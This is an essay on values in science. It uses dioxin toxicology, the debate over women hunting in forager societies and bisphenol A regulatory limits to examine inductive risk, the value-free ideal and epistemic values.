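The choice of significance level can also change the conclusion drawn from real dioxin data. In 1982 the National Toxicology Program, a US government testing programme, reported thyroid tumours in 1 of 69 undosed male rats. At daily doses of 1.4, 7.1 and 71 nanograms per kilogram, the counts were 5 of 48, 6 of 50 and 10 of 50. If dioxin had no effect, chance would produce increases at least this large with probabilities of 0.042, 0.021 and 0.001. The EPA therefore took 1.4 nanograms as the lowest dose with an observed effect. A toxicologist who insisted on the 1 per cent level would have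 recognised an effect only at 71 nanograms, about 50 times higher.

EPA attributed the increase at the lowest dose to dioxin partly because of the figure of 0.042, but also because the increases at the higher doses were so clear. Defenders of the value-free ideal can fairly point out that scientists judge patterns of results as well as single tests, and that the pattern here makes the exact cut-off less important.

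Douglas admits that toxicologists usually take the significance level from the tradition of their field or from a computer package, and she does not argue that these conventions have worked badly. She asks how someone who chose the level deliberately would have to reason. But Carl Cranor, whom she cites, thinks the usual conventions produce too many false negatives, which he estimates cost society more than false positives do.

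### Classifying a doubtful growth

In the mid-1980s, pathologists had introduced new categories for abnormalities in rat livers, hoping to make diagnosis clearer. The seven members of the Working Group used these categories and still disagreed, so they voted. They claimed a consensus whenever at least four agreed, which Douglas points out is only a simple majority.

A pathologist who records every borderline growth as harmless will report few false positives but will miss some tumours, so dioxin will look safer than it is and the public may suffer. If she records every borderline growth as a tumour, she protects the public better but may burden industry with unnecessary rules. Douglas concludes that she needs to weigh these consequences when deciding how to classify such growths.

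Douglas supports hiding from pathologists which dose each rat received, because this helps to stop people from seeing what they want to see. But blinding cancels out a general leaning towards finding tumours only if borderline growths are equally common in every group. The pathologist would then find extra tumours among the undosed rats as well, and the difference between the groups might stay roughly the same. In the Dow experiment, most borderline growths occurred at the two higher doses. These doses had also visibly damaged the liver, so an experienced pathologist could recognise slides from those rats.

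The counts support her doubt. Squire found more tumours than Kociba in both the undosed and the middle-dose rats, and the Working Group found fewer in both, as one would expect if Squire's standard was generally looser and the Working Group's stricter. But the excess in the middle-dose rats over the undosed rats also varied with the reader, from 16 to 35 percentage points.

### Choosing a dose-response model

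People normally take in between 1 and 10 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of dioxin and related compounds per kilogram of body weight a day, according to the EPA. This is at least a hundred times less than the lowest dose in the Dow experiment, so toxicologists have to extrapolate. On a threshold model, dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose. On a linear model without a threshold, the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose but never disappears.

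Each model rests on an assumption that is reasonable for some substances. Toxicologists have long held that even a strong poison is harmless in small enough amounts. But research on radiation in the 1960s showed that a single particle can cause the mutation from which a tumour grows. US regulators extended this reasoning to chemicals that damage DNA, and set the acceptable lifetime risk of cancer at one in a million. Dioxin doesn't clearly fit either model. It does not seem to damage DNA directly, but it strongly promotes the growth of cells that have already mutated.

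The rat livers provide some support for a threshold. At 1 nanogram, the dosed females had no more tumours than the undosed ones on any of the three readings. Lumb (1988), in *Assessment of the Animal Toxicologic Data for TCDD*, quotes the Dow team's conclusion that tumours did not increase in rats whose dose caused slight toxic effects or none. On the 1990 reading, every liver with a tumour at the highest dose also showed toxic damage, as did eight of the nine at the middle dose. Perhaps the damage makes the liver regenerate quickly, and this growth produces the tumours. If so, a dose too small to damage the liver should not cause liver cancer.

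Critics of the threshold answer that 50 rats are too few to reveal a small effect. If 1 nanogram gave tumours to an extra 1 per cent of animals, that would mean an average of half an extra rat in a group of 50, but the same percentage in a population of millions would be a disaster. EPA adds that high doses also damage the livers of male rats, which do not develop liver tumours, so damage cannot fully explain the tumours in females. A dose that is safe for the liver may also not be safe for other organs, since thyroid tumours appeared at 1.4 nanograms.

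A later experiment strengthened the case for a threshold in the liver. The National Toxicology Program's *Target Organs and Levels of Evidence for TR-521* reports no benign liver-cell tumours among 53 female rats given 10 nanograms per kilogram and 13 among 53 given 100. According to *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins*, toxic damage to the liver increased from 10 nanograms upwards, while most tumours appeared at the highest dose. One would expect this pattern if the damage comes before the tumours. The results also fit the Working Group's low counts better than Squire's high ones, although the researchers gave the dioxin by tube five days a week instead of mixing it with food.

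Regulators had to act before these results existed. Wrongly assuming a threshold would protect health too little, while wrongly assuming there was none would impose needless costs on industry. Douglas reports that countries that used a threshold model allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, including the United States. On the rough calculation above, choosing between Squire's count and the Working Group's changes the limit by a factor of only about two, so the choice of model mattered much more for regulation. Toxicologists can fairly easily leave that choice to the regulator by showing the consequences of both models, but they still have to say how plausible each model is. According to *Application of qualitative and quantitative uncertainty assessment tools*, the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed EPA's draft reassessment in 2006 and asked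 for a better justification of EPA's approach to dose-response modelling.

### Direct and indirect roles

If values may influence so many parts of research, scientists might report whatever they like. Douglas guards against this by limiting the roles values may play. A value has a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice. It has an indirect role when it affects only how much evidence the choice requires, given the consequences of error. Douglas allows direct roles when researchers choose their topics, for example, or refuse to experiment on people without consent. When scientists judge data and theories, she allows values only an indirect role.

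A pathologist might think a growth is 40 per cent likely to be a tumour, and believe that missing a tumour is twice as bad as reporting one that isn't there. By the formula for the evidential threshold, she should record a tumour whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 2), or 33 per cent, so she would record one. A colleague who considers the two errors equally bad has a threshold of 50 per cent and would record healthy tissue. Values have an indirect role in both cases because they only set the threshold. Neither pathologist would record a tumour on a slide that was only 5 per cent likely to contain one.

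Values would have a direct role if the pathologist recorded a tumour because she wanted the government to ban dioxin. She would have the same reason to record one on the 5 per cent slide, or even in tissue she knew to be healthy. A pathologist who recorded tissue as healthy to spare the paper industry would break the rule in the same way.

The rule excludes plain dishonesty, but scientists who follow it can still produce misleading totals. Suppose there are ten slides, each 40 per cent likely to contain a tumour. The best estimate is four tumours, but the cautious pathologist reports ten and her colleague reports none. A regulator who cares about health would do better with the figure of four, to which he could add his own safety margin. If the pathologist has already added a margin without telling him, he may add a second one by mistake. This is a good reason to report doubtful slides separately,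 a form of deferral. Douglas objects to such proposals because scientists often cannot calculate how an early choice affects the final result. Her objection is strongest when nobody knows the error rates and weaker when seven experts have just voted on every slide.

### Telling the roles apart

Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, argues that philosophers have drawn the distinction between direct and indirect roles for values in several ways. In Hempel's logical version, values provide no evidence for a hypothesis but can help justify a rule for accepting it. In another version, values may influence what scientists accept as a basis for action but not what they believe. In Douglas's version, which mainly concerns consequences, scientists may consider what will happen if they are wrong, but not what they hope to achieve by making the claim.

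Elliott finds this last version unclear. If scientists declare a pesticide safe, regulators allow it and cancer increases, the cancers are a consequence of error, but they also follow directly from the declaration. Contrasting the consequences of error with intended consequences does not help much, because a true claim may also have effects that nobody intended. He suggests that Douglas could either classify every consideration other than the consequences of error as direct, or contrast intended consequences with those that scientists foresee but do not intend.

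He also asks why scientists should consider the harm done by mistaken claims but not the good done by correct ones. If they are deciding how to act, it seems more sensible to compare all the harms and benefits. In decision theory, the loss from missing a tumour is the difference between the outcomes of missing it and reporting it. If a correct report would save ten lives, missing the tumour loses those ten lives, so a pathologist cannot weigh the error without also weighing the benefit of being right.

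The same reasoning shows how an improper motive can pass as a proper one. Suppose a second pathologist shares the cautious one's values, assigning a loss of 1 to a false report and 2 to a miss. But he also hates the chemical industry, and causing it trouble is worth 0.8 to him whether or not his report is correct. His loss from a false report falls to 0.2, and his loss from a miss rises to 2.8. His threshold therefore falls from 33 per cent to 0.2/3, or about 7 per cent. He still responds to evidence and will not record a tumour on the 5 per cent slide. He would record tumours in tissue he knew to be healthy only if causing trouble were worth more than 1 to him.

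This is a problem for one of Douglas's replies to the complaint that outsiders cannot tell the roles apart. She suggests watching what scientists do as better evidence reduces uncertainty. A value in an indirect role should then matter less, while a value in a direct role should matter as much as before. The second pathologist would pass this test, because his hatred would not affect how he read clear slides. Elliott also objects that a scientific community often cannot wait years for an answer, and that a scientist who never changes his conclusions can always claim that a mistake would be catastrophic.

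Douglas can also point to flagrant cases. She criticised climate sceptics who cited the cooling between the 1940s and the 1970s without mentioning that particles from power stations could explain it. Elliott replies that anyone can condemn people for ignoring relevant evidence without asking what role their values played.

For Elliott, the main difficulty is that the distinction depends on motives. A scientist who chooses a protective dose-response model may not know whether he wants to avoid missing a danger or to hurt the industry. His colleagues are even less able to tell, and journal articles rarely discuss motives. If two members of a team have acceptable motives and a third does not, it is unclear whether their joint paper is junk science. Elliott still thinks the distinction could be part of an ideal for scientists to aim at, much as a moral theory may define right action without being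 a useful guide to everyday decisions. To regulate values in practice, he recommends advisory committees and other forums where scientists, interested groups and the public can examine them.

His criticism is convincing about policing, which matters because Douglas wanted the distinction to separate sound science from junk science. The dioxin slides suggest a better check. Because Dow's slides survived, other pathologists could reread them and find out how much the results depended on the reader, without knowing anyone's motives. Such checks can show the effect of a choice, but not which losses a scientist may consider when making it. Philosophers have proposed several further rules for that, including some about whose values scientists should use.

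### The duty to avoid reckless and negligent harm

Douglas bases the indirect role on the ordinary duty to avoid reckless and negligent harm, which is also why she pays special attention to error. People are reckless when they knowingly impose an unreasonable risk on others, and negligent when they overlook a risk they should have noticed. This duty does not require scientists to bring about the best outcomes for society, so it does not give them a general licence to promote good causes through their findings. A pathologist fails in this duty if she knows that regulators will use her counts but doesn't care what happens if the counts are wrong.

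In Douglas's view, scientists could be exempt from this duty only if the search for truth outweighed everything else or if somebody else could take the duty over. She rejects the first possibility because societies restrict experiments on people and animals even when the results would be informative. They also limit research budgets, as when the United States cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in the 1990s.

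Ernan McMullin argued in 1982, much as Jeffrey had, that the people who apply a theory should weigh the practical consequences. Douglas answers that these people never learn about many of the choices made during research. A regulator who sees only the count "9 of 50" cannot weigh the risk of misjudging a borderline slide. An outsider who took on this task would have to be involved throughout the research, and Douglas thinks the disadvantages of such oversight would outweigh the benefits.

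But the duty can also be assigned in advance through rules. To show that we expect people to consider the consequences of error, Douglas notes that hospitals accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Yet a juror applies a standard of proof set by law, rather than choosing one based on her own view of those consequences. Regulators could likewise fix a significance level, a policy for borderline growths and a default dose-response model before an experiment begins. Toxicologists who followed these rules carefully, and reported any reason to think them unsuitable, would hardly be reckless.

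This arrangement would move many of the value judgments in Douglas's example from toxicologists to public officials, but not all of them, because the rules would not cover every case. The Working Group had new criteria, drawn up to make diagnosis clearer, and its members still had to vote. When the criteria do not settle how to classify a growth, the pathologist has to decide what to record, but she can at least report her uncertainty. If the group published its votes, a regulator could distinguish a slide on which all seven pathologists saw a tumour from one on which they split four to three.

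## Hunting in forager societies: epistemic and non-epistemic values

Anthropologists long held that in societies living on wild food, men hunt and women gather. In 2023 five researchers in Seattle reported that women hunted in 79 per cent of the forager societies for which they had found clear information. A year later, 15 other researchers reread most of the same sources and put the share at 56 per cent. Anthropologists who study hunting have to decide how much evidence is enough, as toxicologists who study dioxin do, but they also have to decide what it is evidence of. Some philosophers argue that social values affect the second decision too, and that nobody can separate epistemic values from non-epistemic ones as the value-free ideal requires.

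### Man the hunter and woman the gatherer

Charles Darwin attributed the evolution of human intelligence mainly to men, who had to hunt and fight off enemies. Later anthropologists developed this idea into the hunting hypothesis, which holds that men's hunting fed women and children and shaped much of what makes humans distinctive. The hypothesis is often called "man the hunter", after a 1968 collection of papers with that title.

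One chapter of that collection already contained evidence against it. The ethnographer James Woodburn had studied the Hadza of Tanzania, who live among large animals much like those our ancestors met. According to *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, he found that Hadza men rarely caught large game and that plants made up most of the diet. Women collected reliable plant foods for themselves and their children.

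In the 1980s feminist anthropologists argued that the evidence did not show whether hunting or gathering had mattered more in human evolution. They thought their colleagues concentrated on hunting because of assumptions that reflected social values. In their rival account, "woman the gatherer", they disputed the importance of men's hunting more than the belief that men did most of it. The 2023 study also challenged that belief.

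### How many societies have women who hunt?

In *The Myth of Man the Hunter*, Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues (2023) began with 391 foraging societies from D-PLACE, a database of more than 1,400 human societies. They found explicit information on hunting for 63 of them, and reports that women hunted in 50 of those 63. They counted a society if an ethnographer wrote that women hunted or killed animals, but not if women only carried the meat home. In the 41 societies where they could tell whether women had meant to hunt, women set out to hunt in 36 and killed animals when a chance arose in the other five. In the 45 societies where they could tell the size of the prey, women hunted large game in 15 (33 per cent). They concluded that their data directly oppose the belief that only men hunt and only women gather, and that the idea of a sexual division between hunting and gathering is misapplied.

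Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues (2024), in *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real*, agree that forager women sometimes hunt, but object to how Anderson and colleagues sampled and coded societies. Anderson and colleagues recorded only whether women hunted, not how often. A society in which hunting supplied 1.2 per cent of what women brought home therefore counted as much as one in which women hunted regularly. The critics graded each society by how often women hunted, using the sources the original study cited. The first row below gives the published result, and the others apply the critics' objections one at a time.

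| Change to the 2023 study | Societies where women hunt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 63 | 79% |
| Leave out 22 societies that are not in D-PLACE | 32 of 41 | 78% |
| Leave out five societies that farm | 46 of 58 | 79% |
| Merge two pairs of names for the same people | 48 of 61 | 79% |
| Add nine omitted societies where ethnographers say women do not hunt | 50 of 72 | 69% |
| Add nine more where ethnographers mention only men | 50 of 81 | 62% |
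| Recode, counting women who hunt at least rarely | 44 of 63 | 70% |
| Recode, counting women who hunt at least sometimes | 35 of 63 | 56% |
| Recode, counting only women who hunt frequently | 21 of 63 | 33% |

Some of the objections make almost no difference to the main figure. Anderson and colleagues said they had taken their societies from D-PLACE, but 22 of the 63 were not in it. Women hunted in 18 of those 22 and, by the same coding, in nearly the same share of the other 41, though the critics take the 18 as a sign of biased selection. Including five farming societies and counting the !Kung and the Agta twice, under second names, also made little difference. In *Correction*, published after readers questioned the study's reliability, Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues (2024) defend a broad use of "forager" that includes small groups who also grow crops.

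The societies that the study left out matter more. The critics found 18 of them in D-PLACE with detailed information on hunting. In nine, ethnographers said that women did not hunt, and in the other nine they mentioned only men hunting. Whether to add the second nine depends on what one infers when an ethnographer doesn't mention women. An ethnographer who took it for granted that hunters are men might not have noticed women hunting. The critics reply that researchers had done long fieldwork in these societies and were unlikely to have missed it.

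The result depends most on how often women must hunt for a society to count. On the critics' own grades, the share of societies that count falls from 70 to 33 per cent as the standard rises from "rarely" to "frequently". The standard also matters for large game. The critics report that women regularly hunted it in only 9 of the 63 societies, or 14 per cent. This is not directly comparable with the original 33 per cent, which was a share of the 45 societies with information on prey size. Counting rare cases raises the critics' figure to 25 of 63, or 40 per cent, but some of these cases are widows who hunted alone, and others are communal whale hunts.

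The two teams also understood the word "hunt" differently from some of the ethnographers they read. Richard Lee wrote of the !Kung of southern Africa that "Women do not hunt", and the critics complain that Anderson and colleagues still counted the !Kung as a society where women hunt. But the critics also grade !Kung women as sometimes hunting small or medium game, so Lee presumably meant something narrower by "hunt". In their correction, Anderson and colleagues explain that they counted any killing of birds or land vertebrates, including trapping and snaring, whether or not the ethnographer called it hunting. Hoffman, Farquharson and Venkataraman cite an older estimate that women hunted in only 13 of 179 societies, or 7 per cent.

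Yes-or-no coding can refute the claim that forager women never hunt, since one reliable case is enough. It cannot show that foragers lack a sexual division of labour, which depends on how much each sex hunts and who does the other work. Anderson and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion from data that support only the weaker one. Their critics do not accuse them of choosing cases deliberately, and readers can recognise the mistake without knowing their politics.

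### The gap argument

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in 1990 that evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. *The Deep Sociality of Science*, an essay on her work in Science for the People, explains that scientists with different assumptions can therefore take the same facts as support for opposing hypotheses. Philosophers call this the gap argument because assumptions have to fill the gap between data and conclusion.

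About 9,000 years ago, mourners at Wilamaya Patjxa, in the Peruvian Andes, put stone points in the grave of an adult woman. According to *Lithic usewear confirms the function of Wilamaya Patjxa projectile points*, marks on the points found at the site indicate that people used them both as projectiles and as knives. The paper concludes that the woman probably hunted large mammals. This follows only if mourners usually chose grave goods that matched the dead person's work. If they gave women tools that had belonged to men, the points are much weaker evidence.

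Invented figures can illustrate how much the assumption matters. Suppose that mourners put points in the graves of half the women who hunted and 2 per cent of those who did not. Finding points in a woman's grave then raises the odds that she hunted by a factor of 25, so a probability of 50 per cent rises to 96 per cent. If mourners often gave the dead other people's tools, and 25 per cent of the women who did not hunt received points, the same discovery only doubles the odds, and the probability rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

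Assumptions of this sort can reflect social values. Anderson and colleagues complain that researchers usually presume that points in a man's grave are hunting tools, but need more persuading when the grave is a woman's. They also mention a Viking grave in Sweden with weapons in it, which archaeologists took for a man's until genetic tests showed in 2017 that it was a woman's.

Such cases show at most that values do fill the gap. Kristen Intemann pointed out in 2005 that it doesn't follow that they should. In *Values in Science*, Douglas therefore calls the feminist criticism a descriptive challenge and thinks it cannot defeat the value-free ideal on its own. A defender of the ideal can welcome the criticism as a way to find and remove values that have crept into science. In the Peruvian case, the assumption about grave goods is a factual claim about burial customs, and archaeologists can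 look for further evidence about it.

To show that non-epistemic values should influence science, and not only that they do, critics of the value-free ideal need to argue that scientists cannot simply wait for better evidence. Justin Biddle made such an argument in 2013, claiming that evidence and epistemic values often fail to settle which assumptions to adopt when scientists need them, even if later evidence might. According to Elliott, Biddle thinks it is impractical to suspend judgment in every such case and better to let non-epistemic values resolve the uncertainty.

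This is more convincing for dioxin than for human evolution. Regulators have to set a limit while people are being exposed, but anthropologists can say that they do not know whether hunting or gathering mattered more. Venkataraman and colleagues note that people have misused the old orthodoxy to justify misogyny. By the argument from inductive risk, this misuse is a reason to demand good evidence before asserting the orthodoxy, but it is not a reason to believe that women hunted.

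Longino's own remedy concerns scientific communities more than individual scientists. She thinks a community produces knowledge only if it has public forums for criticism, responds to that criticism, shares some standards and grants its members equal intellectual authority unless there is reason not to. People with different values can then expose assumptions that others overlook. The hunting dispute partly followed this pattern. Feminist anthropologists questioned an assumption about men, other anthropologists questioned the new study's coding, and Anderson and colleagues then published the page numbers readers needed to check it. A defender of the ideal could accept Longino's rules too, since they may be the best way to filter values out.

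### Kuhn's values and Longino's

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in 1977 that no set of rules can choose between theories for scientists. He thought that they rely on shared values instead, and listed five:

- accuracy, or agreement with observations;
- consistency, both within the theory and with other accepted theories;
- scope, or the ability to explain more than the data that prompted the theory;
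- simplicity;
- fruitfulness, or the tendency to lead to new discoveries.

Two scientists can share these values and still choose different theories, because they weigh or interpret the values differently. On this view, science remains objective as long as scientists keep social and ethical values out of the choice.

Longino proposed an alternative list of values in the 1990s. It starts with empirical adequacy, which is close to Kuhn's accuracy, but continues with novelty, ontological heterogeneity, complexity of interaction, applicability to human needs and the diffusion of power. A theory has ontological heterogeneity if it represents differences among the individuals it describes. Douglas explains that feminist scientists value ontological heterogeneity for this reason, and novelty because traditional theories were so often sexist.

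The two lists can favour different accounts of hunting. An account that gives all foragers the same division of labour would be simple. Someone who values heterogeneity would prefer one that allows for the Aka of central Africa, among whom net hunting was compulsory for women but optional for men. While most anthropologists accepted the "man the hunter" view, it was favoured by consistency with accepted theories but not by novelty. Kuhn's values can also count against that view. At Wilamaya Patjxa, archaeologists concluded that a woman buried with hunting tools had hunted, partly because this was simpler than supposing that women were given men's tools.

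Longino thinks that Kuhn's selection of values was arbitrary and that her own, which arise from a concern for social justice, are equally plausible standards for choosing theories. If she is right, a scientist cannot exclude political values just by keeping to Kuhn's list. Phyllis Rooney supports this conclusion with episodes from the history of physics in which, she finds, cultural or religious values shaped what physicists regarded as purely epistemic standards. She has since described a "borderlands" between the epistemic and the non-epistemic. If nobody can tell the two apart, the value-free ideal is incoherent, because it permits only epistemic values.

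Steel (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk*, replies that epistemic values are those that promote the attainment of truth, either intrinsically or extrinsically. Internal consistency promotes it intrinsically, because a theory that contradicts itself cannot be entirely true. Testability promotes it extrinsically, because scientists who prefer testable theories will find their mistakes sooner, even though being testable does not make a theory more likely to be true. Steel allows that a feature can promote truth in one context and not in another. For example, when data are noisy, a simple curve often predicts new observations better than a complicated one that passes through every point, but a simple curve may mislead when the real pattern is complicated.

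This account deals well with Rooney's examples. A physicist may prefer simple laws for religious reasons, and the preference may still help her find true ones. The account also implies that some of Longino's values can be epistemic. If every existing theory relies on the same untested assumption about women, researchers who look for novel theories may be more likely to find a true one. Diversity in a research group is a matter of social justice, but it can also help researchers find true theories. Intemann, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science*, argues that people with diverse experiences can scrutinise background assumptions more rigorously. It is harder to see how favouring the diffusion of power would make a theory more likely to be true.

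Elliott objects that Steel's distinction is clear in principle but gives scientists little guidance in practice, because they cannot be sure which values promote truth in their own field. An anthropologist may not know whether a simple account of foraging is more likely to be right until she has studied many more societies. Elliott concludes that Steel's account might save the value-free ideal as a description of a perfect state, but not as a rule for researchers to follow.

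The objection weakens the value-free ideal more than it weakens the argument from inductive risk. Scientists who follow the ideal have to classify every value that might influence them as epistemic or non-epistemic, including doubtful ones such as simplicity. They can apply the argument from inductive risk without classifying simplicity, because they only have to recognise that some consequences of error, such as cancer, are clearly non-epistemic. Douglas also accepts that distinctive epistemic values exist, but denies that they can decisively guide inference.

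### Claims with values in their terms

Anna Alexandrova has argued that some hypotheses, which she calls mixed claims, contain a value judgment in their terms. One example is that people with several friends have greater well-being than people with none. This is an empirical hypothesis, but nobody can test it without deciding what well-being consists in, which is partly a question about what makes a life good. The term "poverty" also involves a value judgment, as does "safe" when people apply it to a drug or an AI model.

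The choice of definition can change a finding. Suppose every household's income rises by 10 per cent after inflation. If a household is poor when it cannot afford a fixed basket of goods, poverty falls, provided some households were just below the line. If a household is poor when it has less than 60 per cent of the median income, poverty stays the same, because the median has also risen by 10 per cent. Two economists who agree about every household's income could therefore disagree about whether growth had reduced poverty.

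An obvious reply is that scientists can make such claims conditional on a definition. The economist would report that poverty fell if "poor" means unable to afford the basket, and let others decide whether that definition is right. Carl Hempel treated some value judgments in much the same way. According to Franco's *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science*, Hempel distinguished judgments that an action is good for reaching a given goal (instrumental) from judgments that the goal itself is good (categorical). Scientists can restate an instrumental judgment as an empirical claim about means and ends, and test it without endorsing the goal.

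Elliott answers that someone still has to choose the definition. An economist can state exactly how she calculates gross domestic product, but her decision to report it instead of the United Nations' Human Development Index is still a value judgment. Defenders may say that this decision belongs with the choice of research topics, where the ideal allows values a role. But Tim Lewens argued in 2025 that the case for a definition sometimes rests on scientific reasoning as well as on values, so the choice is not wholly outside science. Avoiding such terms altogether would not help either, because economists could then hardly study poverty.

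The conditional reply still works when readers can see the alternatives. An economist who reports poverty under both definitions lets readers decide which one matters. Her choice of those two definitions still reflects a view about what is worth measuring, but it no longer determines whether poverty counts as having fallen.

A claim's conditions are easily lost when other people repeat it, as happened in the hunting dispute. The 79 per cent figure depended on counting any killing of a bird or land vertebrate as hunting, however rarely it happened. Venkataraman and colleagues point out that the newspaper *El País* reported the study under the headline "Women have always hunted as much as men". Venkataraman later told PsyPost that an agenda with little connection to science had driven the press coverage.

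The dispute also contains mixed claims. Anderson and colleagues wrote of women's "significant role" in hunting. Among the Batek of Malaysia, women caught 22 per cent of the bamboo rats, but only 2 per cent by weight of all the animals hunted without blowpipes. Whether that is significant depends partly on what one values about a contribution. The critics also make a judgment about what deserves recognition when they complain that concentrating on hunting belittles gathering, childcare and the other work that forager women do.

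### What the argument from inductive risk needs

Steel uses the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values to clarify and defend the argument from inductive risk. Critics of the value-free ideal often assume that they have to reject this distinction, which Steel considers a mistake. If illness and lost income were no different in kind from accuracy, the ideal would not forbid scientists to weigh them. Critics who rely on inductive risk therefore have good reason to keep the distinction, at least for clear cases.

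De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2016), in *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal*, think that supporters of the inductive risk argument concede too much to defenders of the ideal. Both sides assume that contextual values, which are roughly social and ethical ones, never have a proper role in determining what the evidence is. Douglas's rule that values may play only an indirect role when scientists judge data is one version of this assumption. A defender of the ideal could therefore accept the argument and retreat to a narrower ideal, on which values may affect what scientists accept but not how strongly the evidence supports it. They conclude that anyone who wants to challenge the ideal must reject the shared assumption.

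The retreat would be a real concession, because Douglas's definition of the ideal covers acceptance as well as the evaluation of evidence. But de Melo-Martín and Intemann are right that inductive risk does not cover every value judgment that affects evidence, though it does cover some of the coding in the hunting study. The critics counted between 8 and 16 false positives among the 50 societies where women supposedly hunted, and 2 false negatives among the other 13. When a sentence about women driving game is ambiguous, a coder can be wrong about what happened, and she might weigh the harm of repeating an old stereotype against the harm of starting a new myth.

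Whether trapping a lizard counts as hunting depends on how the coder defines hunting. She may already know exactly what the women did, so more evidence about the lizard could not show that she had made a mistake. Her decision still changes the evidence, and a social value could influence it. This does not show that social values ought to settle the decision, because she can choose the definition that fits her question. Small animals are relevant if she wants to know whether women supplied meat, but much less relevant to the hunting hypothesis, whose conclusions about human evolution rested mainly on the pursuit of large game.

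## Bisphenol A: legitimate value judgments and bias

An anthropologist can legitimately choose a definition of hunting that suits her question, but a chemical company that chooses a test to suit its product seems to be doing something worse. People who reject the value-free ideal have to explain why. If scientists may weigh the consequences of error, the company could claim to be weighing the consequences for itself. Research on bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, shows how difficult the difference is to explain.

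### Opposite results from industry and government

BPA mimics the hormone oestrogen, as Charles Dodds reported in 1936, years before chemists made plastic from it. Traces leach into food and drink, and toxicologists disagree about whether such small amounts are harmful.

Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, found that 94 of the 115 animal studies of low doses published by the end of 2004 reported significant effects. Thirty-one publications reported effects below 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, the dose US regulators considered safe. More than 90 per cent of the government-funded studies reported effects, but none of the industry-funded ones did. Vom Saal and Welshons (2006), in *Large effects from small exposures*, put the number of industry-funded studies at 11. If funding had made no difference, the probability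 that all 11 would be among the 21 studies without effects would be about one in two billion.

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, but we cannot tell from the counts which side was wrong. Vom Saal and Hughes attributed the disagreement partly to the choice of animals, because many of the studies that found no effects used the CD-SD rat, a strain they considered insensitive to oestrogen. Toxicologists can check for this with a positive control, a group of animals given a chemical already known to have the effect. If these animals do not respond either, the experiment provides no evidence about whether BPA is harmless. According to vom Saal and Welshons, some studies had no positive control and a few misrepresented its results. They quote a US expert panel that wanted researchers to choose animals based on their responsiveness, "not on convenience and familiarity".

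*Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies*, a defence of the industry-sponsored experiments, points out that US government scientists had detected the effects of other oestrogenic chemicals in the same kind of rat. But sensitivity is a matter of degree. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* describes a mouse experiment in which the natural hormone had an effect only at a very high dose. For many effects, BPA is about 1,000 times weaker than the hormone, so these mice would be unlikely to respond to less than 10 milligrams of BPA per kilogram, 200 times the official safe dose.

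The studies that found effects may also be misleading. A researcher who tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive, so a long list of significant effects is weaker evidence than it seems. Vom Saal also had a stake in the controversy, since his own group's findings in mice had started it. In 2018 the US government published CLARITY-BPA, a two-year study of rats. Its researchers found scattered differences at the lower doses but no consistent pattern, although a high dose of the natural hormone had clear effects in the same experiment.

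### Two limits a thousandfold apart

Regulators also disagreed about bisphenol A's tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without an appreciable risk to health. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) lists the limits proposed by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR). The table gives them in nanograms per kilogram of body weight.

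| Year | Agency | Tolerable daily intake (ng/kg) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EFSA | 50,000 | Lower body and organ weights in rats and mice |
| 2015 | EFSA (provisional) | 4,000 | Kidney changes in mice |
| 2021 | EFSA (draft) | 0.04 | More Th17 immune cells in mice |
| 2023 | EFSA | 0.2 | More Th17 immune cells in mice |
| 2023 | BfR | 200 | Lower sperm counts in rats |

Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023) cut the limit 20,000-fold in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, their opinion for EFSA. They relied on an experiment in which pregnant and nursing mice drank water containing BPA. The offspring had a larger share of Th17 cells, which help to cause inflammation, in their spleens. From these data the panel calculated a cautious estimate of the dose that raises the share by 40 per cent, 530 nanograms per kilogram. It multiplied this by 0.0155 to find the equivalent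 human dose, 8.2 nanograms per kilogram, then divided by a safety factor of 50 and rounded up to set the limit at 0.2 nanograms per kilogram.

The factor of 50 is the product of 2.5 for differences between mice and people, 10 for differences among people, and 2 for the remaining uncertainty. On average, the experts thought it 57 to 73 per cent likely that some relevant harmful effect begins below 8.2 nanograms. They chose the extra factor of 2 to bring that probability down to about 50 per cent. The panel stated this evidential threshold openly, but no experiment could have shown that 50 per cent was the right target. Experts who were more worried about illness could have aimed for 10 per cent and used a larger factor.

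BfR's *Bisphenol A* (2023) uses two experiments in which BPA lowered the sperm counts of rats. Allowing for uncertainty, the institute calculated that the limit should lie between 140 and 39,000 nanograms based on one experiment, and between 200 and 78,000 based on the other. It averaged the two lowest figures and rounded to 200. This is well below the middles of the two ranges, which are roughly 2,000 and 4,000 nanograms on a logarithmic scale, so BfR was being cautious too. Its higher limit therefore does not show that German scientists cared less about health.

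The agencies disagreed mainly about the mice. BfR objected that the animals with more Th17 cells were otherwise healthy. In the CLARITY-BPA programme, researchers tested rats for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found nothing harmful, even at 125 million times EFSA's new limit. The mice had also lived in cages made of polycarbonate, which is produced from BPA, so nobody knows how much BPA they received in total.

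BfR also rejects EFSA's conversion from mice to humans, which relied on measurements from one or two animals over a single hour. BfR's median conversion factor is 0.56, about 36 times EFSA's. Changing only this factor would have raised EFSA's limit to 530 × 0.56/50, or about 6 nanograms. The conversion therefore accounts for a large part of the thousandfold gap, and the remaining factor of about 30 comes from the choice of effect and studies, and from the treatment of uncertainty.

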